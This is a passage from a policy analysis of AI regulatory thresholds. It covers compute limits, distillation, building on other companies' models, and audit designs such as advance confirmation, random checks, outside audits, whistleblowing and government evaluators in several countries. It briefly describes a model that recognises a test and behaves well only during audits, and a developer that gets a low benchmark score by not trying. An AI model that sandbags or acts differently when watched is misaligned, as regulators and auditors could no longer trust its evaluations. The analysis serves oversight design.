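Not all lawyers read the guidelines this way. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that the original model's compute counts toward a distilled model's, at least when deciding whether the distilled model is general-purpose. The guidelines offer some support, because they mention distillation when explaining why a provider's later versions count as the same model. But they also say explicitly that the larger model's training need not count, and this more specific statement would probably prevail.

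If the company also sells the larger model, it keeps its duties for that model after distillation. Its duties are less clear if it keeps the larger model in-house. The Commission treats a model as being on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product, but does not say whether producing training data is such a process. In New York, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the company would keep that status whatever it did with the small model. A competitor that distilled the large model through paid access would not acquire that status by doing so.

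A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it first works through a hard problem in 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 2 × 10¹⁶. None of these operations count toward its training compute. The training that teaches a model to reason well does count, but the developer can raise the limit on reasoning after release without more training.

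These methods have ordinary commercial uses. Small models are cheaper to run, and customers want better answers to hard questions. A regulator who finds a capable model below the threshold therefore cannot infer that the developer was trying to avoid the rules.

### Building on another company's model

A company can avoid most of the training compute by starting from a model someone else trained. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third rule as a high threshold that excludes the vast majority of developers.

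The Commission made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A fixed limit would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. But under the relative limit, a company that starts from a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP can modify it with up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without becoming a provider, even though that is three times the compute at which the law presumes systemic risk in a new model.

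A model just below the EU threshold can also be modified to exceed it without any company having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. The second company has used less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider. The first company did not make the modification, so the extra compute does not count against it. If the first company had done the same work itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. The one-third test is only indicative, and the Commission could still designate the model if it learned of it.

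The outcome depends on who owns each part, as with the blocks of Irish forest. The guidelines count work that another firm does on the provider's behalf, which guards against the most obvious abuse. They do not explain how to treat a chain of independent companies that each add a little less than a third.

Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* notes that both states' laws count compute from later training of an earlier foundation model. New York's law exempts companies that only host a model or build applications on it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These rules leave unclear how much of the original compute a company must count when it retrains someone else's model.

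### No established evidence of bunching

If developers were limiting training compute to avoid these duties, models should cluster just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, as English solar farms did just below 50 MW. No study appears to have tested for this, so it is unknown whether developers have responded to the thresholds.

Such a study would be difficult. Many developers no longer publish the size of their models or training data, so public databases rely heavily on outsiders' estimates. An estimate that is off by up to 30% could put a model built with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP anywhere from 6.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.29 × 10²⁵, so models clustered just below the threshold would appear spread across both sides of it. The amount of compute developers use also changes quickly, so the distribution from before the law would be a poor guide to what they would have built without the law.

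The Commission has better data, but only for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. It could see an unusual gap in the figures it receives for those models, but not the matching peak below the threshold, because providers there file nothing about systemic risk. It can now ask those providers for figures, using the same powers as in its August requests.

The leading developers are unlikely to keep their models just under the threshold, because they compete on capability and a model limited to 10²⁵ FLOP would fall far behind. Avoidance is more plausible among medium-sized companies whose models would end up near the threshold anyway. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

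### Raising or lowering the threshold

Supporters see compute as a first filter for deciding which models a regulator should examine more closely. They think the filter should exclude the great majority of developers at low cost and miss few dangerous models, but need not measure danger accurately. When the threshold was new, it did exclude most developers at low cost. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reports that only a handful of companies had trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and that doing so cost tens of millions of euros. Companies that can spend that much on training can also afford to file a notification.

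The EU's filter also lets providers rebut over-classification and the Commission designate models that were under-classified. Providers have a motive to correct only over-classification, so the Commission must find under-classified models itself. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Whistleblowers may help, because engineers who worked on a training run would know roughly how large it was, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for them.

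Critics say the threshold is becoming a less reliable indicator of capability. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) attributes this to greater efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to.

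Cheaper chips and better algorithms create separate problems for the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and the two problems call for opposite changes. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to train models with that much compute, so the stricter tier includes more models that are no longer among the most advanced. Raising the threshold would fix this. As algorithms improve, developers can reach a given capability with less compute, so models that would once have been above the threshold end up below it. Covering those models would require a lower threshold.

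The two effects can be large. In the example from Anthropic's policy described earlier, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year. After two years at that rate, a threshold meant to single out the most advanced models would have to rise ninefold, from 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold meant to catch every model as capable as the original ones would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model trained with one-eightieth of the computation needed to reach the first threshold could still exceed the second.

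Whether the threshold should go up or down therefore depends on its purpose. The AI Act defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this is not a fixed level, which favours raising the threshold as models improve. The argument is reasonable for new and poorly understood risks, which are likely to appear first in the strongest models. It is weaker for a risk like help with biological weapons, because a model that could give such help two years ago can still give it today, however much other models have improved. Raising the threshold would not reduce that danger, though better defences might.

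The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation from Parliament, and the law requires it to take account of better algorithms and hardware. It listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 but gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This order is unfortunate if the threshold rises, because the Commission would depend more on designation to catch dangerous models below it.

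Another option is to add a second measure. The European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) describes how experts convened by the Commission's research centre studied alternatives between September 2024 and June 2025, and the guidelines leave open the use of benchmarks. A benchmark score would follow capability more closely than compute does. But the developer would usually run the test, and could get a low score if it wanted one by not trying very hard.

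## Audit and verification designs for AI classification

A developer that runs its own benchmarks or estimates its own training compute supplies the evidence used to assign its risk tier. Regulators can rely less on that evidence in several ways, but each corrects only some errors. A design that helps developers avoid honest mistakes may do nothing to stop deliberate misreporting.

The table rates seven designs. Nobody has compared them on AI systems, so the ratings are judgements, based largely on the environmental cases.

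| Design | Against honest error | Against underreporting | Against splitting | Tried on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance confirmation | Strong | Weak | Weak | Yes, in South Korea |
| Notification of higher tiers | Weak | Weak | Weak | Yes, in Vietnam |
| Random checks of exemptions | Moderate | Strong if inspectors test the product | Moderate | No, rests on analogy |
| Outside audits | Strong | Strong if the developer does not choose the auditor | Moderate | Yes, but only with auditors the developer chose |
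| Whistleblower protection | Weak | Strong | Strong | Laws exist, but no evidence on tiers |
| Reclassification after changes | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Yes, in Canada and Vietnam |
| Government evaluators | Strong | Strong | Strong | Only in voluntary forms |

The table leaves out developers that actually change a product to qualify for a lower tier, because only moving the threshold or changing the duties on either side of it would alter that behaviour.

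### Asking the ministry first in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act sets extra duties for "high-impact" AI, such as software that screens job or loan applicants. A business judges for itself whether its system is high-impact, but it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm its judgment. Asia Business Daily reported that, under the draft decree, officials would consider the area of use, the severity of the risk and the potential harm to fundamental rights, and reply within 30 days. Foreign companies above a certain size make the request through a local representative, according to the law firm Shin & Kim.

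The procedure is best suited to honest errors. In the experiments on the EU's AI Act, lawyers and practitioners disagreed about hard cases. A ministry's ruling would settle such a case before the product went on sale. The ruling would also strengthen the deterrent, because doubt about the rule would no longer lower the penalty the developer expects.

Confirmation does much less to prevent underreporting, because officials rule on the system as the developer describes it. A company that leaves a ranking function out of its description could obtain an official letter for a system that differs from the one it sells, and customers might trust that letter. The ministry can limit this risk by confirming only the system as described and treating the letter as void if the description was false.

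A developer that expects an unwelcome answer about its system's risk tier can also choose not to ask. One remedy is to stop a developer from claiming an honest mistake if it had doubts and didn't disclose them. This would matter in Europe, where a provider that misclassifies a system by mistake and corrects the error on time pays no fine. An authority would still have to prove that the developer had doubts, and the developer's internal emails may be the only evidence.

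Confirming classifications also takes a lot of expert time. If businesses sent 3,000 requests a year and each took an official three days, the ministry would need about 41 full-time staff who understood both the law and the software. They would spend most of their time on cautious developers, who are the least likely to be hiding anything. An official with 30 days to decide a doubtful case also has a reason to choose the stricter tier, since critics are more likely to complain about a dangerous system the ministry cleared than about a harmless one it regulated too strictly.

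South Korea also uses government purchasing to encourage honest classification. Shin & Kim note that high-impact systems that have undergone an impact assessment receive priority. If this preference earned a developer €100,000 in extra profit, it would cut the net cost of a higher tier from €300,000 to €200,000 without removing any safeguard. Only companies that sell to the government benefit.

Critics disagree about whether the high-impact tier in South Korea's AI Basic Act is too wide or too narrow. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the think tank ITIF objects that the Act's definitions cover ordinary tools. The technology trade association CCIA (2025) raised concerns about the draft process for deciding which systems are high-impact. Korean civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S.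 Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025), and many critics thought the definition far too narrow. The ministry could help settle the argument by publishing how many businesses have asked it to confirm whether their systems are high-impact and how often it disagreed with their own view, but it does not appear to have published either figure.

### Self-classification and notification in Vietnam

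Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, sorts AI systems into three risk tiers, according to VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*. The provider classifies its own system before anyone uses it. Index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low* reports that a government decree makes the provider responsible for the accuracy and honesty of the result. The decree covers AI systems but not the models inside them, so a company that only trains a general-purpose model has nothing to classify until somebody builds a system with it.

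The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins says the provider of a medium- or high-risk system must also prepare a dossier explaining the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *RT AI Toolkit*, providers of low-risk systems do not have to notify anyone, but a provider that is unsure of the tier needs to seek guidance from the authorities. In South Korea, seeking such guidance is optional.

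Under a notification rule, the ministry learns least about the systems most likely to be in too low a tier. A provider that wrongly classifies a high-risk system as medium-risk still has to file a dossier, which an official may read and question. If the provider classifies the system as low-risk instead, it files nothing, so the larger misstatement is less likely to be caught. The EU avoids part of this problem by making providers register systems that are on its high-risk list but that they have judged exempt.

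The penalty may also be small. VietNamNet reported on a draft of the law that set a maximum fine of 2 billion dong, or about €65,000. If complying with the higher tier cost €300,000, a developer would save money on average by under-classifying unless the chance of detection exceeded 82%. Compliance probably costs less in Vietnam than in Europe, but even at €30,000 the threshold would be 32%.

The Vietnamese ministry does not appear to have published a count of notifications. Any early count would omit many systems already in use, because their providers have 12 months to comply, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam's AI Law*.

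### Random checks of declared exemptions

An authority can randomly sample only the systems it can list. The EU's register of exempted systems would provide such a list, but Vietnam's notifications omit the low-risk systems that an inspector would most want to sample.

Suppose an authority inspects 10% of the exempted systems, and an inspection catches 70% of wrong classifications. A provider that under-classifies then has a 7% chance of detection (0.10 × 0.70). With a higher-tier cost of €300,000 and a fine of F, honesty is as cheap as under-classification when

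0.07 × (€300,000 + F) = €300,000,

which gives a fine of about €4 million. The table shows how the figure changes with the number and quality of inspections.

| Systems inspected | Errors caught per inspection | Chance of detection | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 7% | €3.99 million |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | €3.03 million |
| 25% | 70% | 17.5% | €1.41 million |
| 50% | 70% | 35% | €0.56 million |
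| 100% | 70% | 70% | €0.13 million |

The AI Act's maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or more, which is enough to deter it even at the lowest rate of inspection. But a firm with a turnover of €50 million faces a maximum of €1.5 million, so the authority would have to inspect about 24% of such firms' systems. For start-ups like the one in the earlier example, with a maximum fine of €150,000, it would have to inspect 95%. Random checks with those fines cannot deter a start-up whose owners care only about money.

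These figures also assume that everyone the authority catches pays the fine. If half of them persuade it that they made an honest mistake, the fine needed at a 7% chance of detection doubles to about €8 million. Repeated checks lower the fine needed. If the authority draws a new 10% sample every year and the inspections are independent, a product that stays on sale for five years has about a 30% chance of detection, and the fine needed falls to about €690,000. It would fall less if some errors were so well hidden that every inspector missed them.

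Random checks also allow an authority to estimate how often providers wrongly exempt their systems, a figure missing from every AI case so far. Suppose providers exempt 1,000 systems, 100 of them wrongly, and inspectors catch 70% of the errors in the systems they check. An authority that inspected a random 100 exemptions would expect to include 10 wrong ones and catch seven. If it knew the 70% detection rate from repeat inspections, it could divide seven by 0.7 and estimate that 10% of exemptions were wrong. If providers had also correctly declared another 400 systems high-risk, the false negative rate would be 20% (100 of 500), leaving aside systems that nobody registered. An estimate from only 100 inspections would be rough, but better than inferring misconduct from incentives.

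Inspectors will also reject some correct exemptions. If they reject 5% of them, 100 inspections would produce between four and five false findings alongside the seven true ones, so nearly two in five findings would be wrong. A second reviewer should therefore examine each finding before the authority orders a provider to move its system into the higher tier.

An authority could catch more errors by inspecting suspicious systems instead of a random sample. If this tripled the share of wrong exemptions among the systems inspected, 100 inspections would catch 21 instead of 7. But developers would learn what attracts attention and word their registrations to avoid it, and the authority could no longer estimate the overall error rate. It could divide its inspections between the two methods.

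No authority appears to have checked AI classifications this way. The Gujarat trial is encouraging, but it combined random rechecks with three other reforms. Inspectors would also need to use the software, since Norwegian officials found more violations when they visited firms than when firms filled in the form themselves. A visit raises fewer worries about trade secrets than publication, because the provider shows the product only to an official.

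### Outside audits of frontier developers

A product inspector might be able to tell in a day whether a CV-sorting tool ranks people. Judging whether a frontier model has crossed a capability threshold takes longer and requires much rarer skills, so most proposals for these models rely on specialist auditors.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), whose launch was reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026), a plan he wrote with 47 co-authors and released the same week, defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information.

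The plan has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit gives. The first roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, and the fourth would give "treaty-grade" assurance, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. At the highest level, auditors verify continuously and use methods that work even if the developer tries to deceive them. In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss such deception as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose engines ran cleanly only during emissions tests. A developer, or a model that recognises a test, could similarly behave well only during an audit.

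In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage proposes auditing the whole organisation instead of one model at a time. The audit would cover models that a company uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. This would help against splitting, because an auditor who sees only a small released model may not learn that the company distilled it from a much larger one it kept in-house. An auditor of the whole company would probably find both.

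Whether the audits would be honest depends on who chooses, pays, accredits and checks the auditors. The most advanced American plan lets developers choose and pay their own. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the companies and a White House task force agreed that each company would hire an external safety auditor by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that each must also form an internal monitoring team, and that there is no penalty for missing the date.

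As in Gujarat before the reform, each company will hire the auditor that judges it. The timing is also awkward, because the companies will choose their auditors before there is an agreed standard for the audit. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the dates for control standards fall in January.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress goes slightly further. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could not tie their payment to the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The ban on contingent payment is useful, but evaluators would still depend on developers for repeat work, as Gujarat's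 auditors did.

Audit fees could go into a common pool and auditors could be assigned by lottery, as in the Gujarat reform. The government could accredit the auditors, and a second team could repeat some of their work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that there are roughly five frontier labs. If each had four audits a year, repeating 20% of the 20 audits, the same share as in Gujarat, would mean four repeat audits a year.

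Such a small market also weakens the analogy. A lottery among three or four qualified firms would soon send every auditor to every lab, and an auditor that displeased a lab might lose other consulting work from it. A regulator also could not easily copy the bonus for accuracy. Two teams testing the same model may disagree in good faith because one draws out more of its ability, whereas teams measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. A bonus for agreement would then discourage the better team from reporting what it found.

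Another option is to let someone who loses money when a model is more dangerous than its rating choose the auditor. Brundage has discussed pressure from insurers, large purchasers and investors. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to want an accurate audit, at least for ordinary losses. A catastrophe larger than its capital would bankrupt the insurer whether the bill was ten times or a thousand times what it could pay, so it has little reason to care about the difference.

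Expert auditors would be expensive as well as scarce. The Decoder reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff. Auditors would also learn the secrets of several competing developers. To protect a developer's methods, they could work on its premises and give the full report only to the regulator, but then the public could not check their conclusion. METR's redacted reviews of Anthropic already have this drawback.

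### Employees who report a wrong tier

An auditor has to discover what some employees already know. A product manager, for example, knows whether the company designed a "summary" module to rank people. An employee may also know that two seemingly separate products are parts of one plan, so whistleblowing is one of the few checks that work well against splitting a system into separate products.

Whistleblowing can expose false classifications even when each person who knows is unlikely to report. If 20 people know that a classification is false and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the developer faces an 18% chance of exposure, more than twice the 7% from random checks. Combining whistleblowing with random checks raises the chance to about 24%. The fine needed to remove the gain from avoiding a higher tier that costs €300,000 then falls to €950,000, from about €4 million with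 random checks alone. A start-up in which only three people know faces a 3% chance of a report, so whistleblowing helps least with the small firms that fines also fail to deter.

The chances are not really independent, because one dismissal can silence everyone else. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and that one said they believed it was "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". This is one side's account and does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them, but colleagues who believe it may keep quiet whether or not it is true.

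California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks. This protection mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage those risks, so an engineer who noticed a false compute estimate might not qualify. A June 2026 draft of the federal Great American AI Act also included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

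Protecting whistleblowers costs the government little and doesn't delay products, but it won't expose an honest mistake that the whole team shares. Employees can also be wrong, or angry about something else. Confidential reporting to a regulator lets the developer respond and keeps its trade secrets from becoming public.

### Changes after the first classification

A correct tier can become wrong when the developer updates the system or a customer finds a new use for it. In Vietnam, a customer inherits the provider's classification but must reassess it after materially modifying the system or changing how it is used, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam’s new Law on Artificial Intelligence* adds that the customer must consult the supplier about whether the original tier still fits. The supplier knows the system best, but it may prefer to keep its original classification.

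The weak point in such rules is the word "materially", because the company that would bear the duties usually decides first whether a change is large enough. It can also split a large change into many small ones. If ten updates each improve a model's score on a dangerous task by 5%, the score rises by 63% in total, but a developer that compares each version only with the one before will never see more than a 5% change. Regulators can prevent this by requiring developers to compare each new version with the one that last went through classification.

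A rule could also set fixed triggers for reassessment, such as a new type of personal data or a new group of users. An inspector could check for these in product records without judging whether the change was important. But a developer that updates its product every week would have to reassess it often, sometimes after harmless changes, so the first step should be a short check rather than a full reclassification. Canada already requires departments to update their assessments when a system's functions change, though no study appears to show how often they do.

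### Government evaluators in three American bills

A government can also test models with its own staff. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals pending in Congress in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

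| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Main control | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards and power to block release |

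The MONITOR Act changes the developer's position most clearly, because it replaces self-classification with advance approval. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But a licensing law still has to define which models need a licence, and the developer will usually be the first to know whether its model fits the definition.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would do more to address missing information. Its evaluators would test models both before internal use and before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could require companies to stay within limits on capability growth and to maintain human oversight. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would make under-classification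 more expensive even when no inspector noticed it.

The other two bills would leave the testing to independent organisations. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supported an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that no fixed rule can keep up with the technology. He favours a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could improve their methods, but it could also reward leniency if developers choose the verifier. Accountability for outcomes would do little to discourage leniency when the risk is a rare catastrophe, because a careless verifier could work for years before a mistake caused visible harm.

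The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry, because there are so few labs. It also warns that the strength of a requirement for approval before release is limited by CAISI's capacity to test. If five labs each produced six major models a year and each evaluation took 60 days, the government would need about five teams working without a break. With two teams, it could evaluate 12 of the 30 models and would have to rush or delay the rest. Officials who fear blame for a disaster might also hold back harmless models, so a developer would need a quick way to appeal.

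Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt models. At the ninefold annual rate in Anthropic's earlier example, the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms would grow 27-fold in those 18 months, so evaluators would begin with tests designed for much weaker models.

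### Amodei's proposals and regulatory capture

Some developers have asked for stricter checks on themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and the pace of frontier development (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily, and Amodei had earlier called for such evaluators to have access like an employee's. That access could address the main weakness of METR's reviews, in which Anthropic decided what the reviewers saw, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement.

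Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and suggested that the government be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. A leading company could gain from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A $10 million evaluation programme would take 0.1% of revenue from a developer earning $10 billion, but 10% from one earning $100 million. Charging developers for evaluations in proportion to their revenue would remove much of this advantage.

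Other critics worry that the leading companies will obtain rules that are too weak. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's October draft put its business interests ahead of safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in telling Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent, and that the government should set the standards.

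A rule can be good even if a company has an interest in it, so it is more useful to ask what the rule would have required of that company's own models. Under Anthropic's October draft, the government could block a model only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Rapid automation of AI research would not be enough by itself to block a model, although that was the threshold Anthropic came closest to in 2026. Amodei's November proposals do cover it, so they would restrict the company more than its own draft bill would. They would also require a new classification decision about when an updated model counts as a new one and the 60 to 90 days begin.
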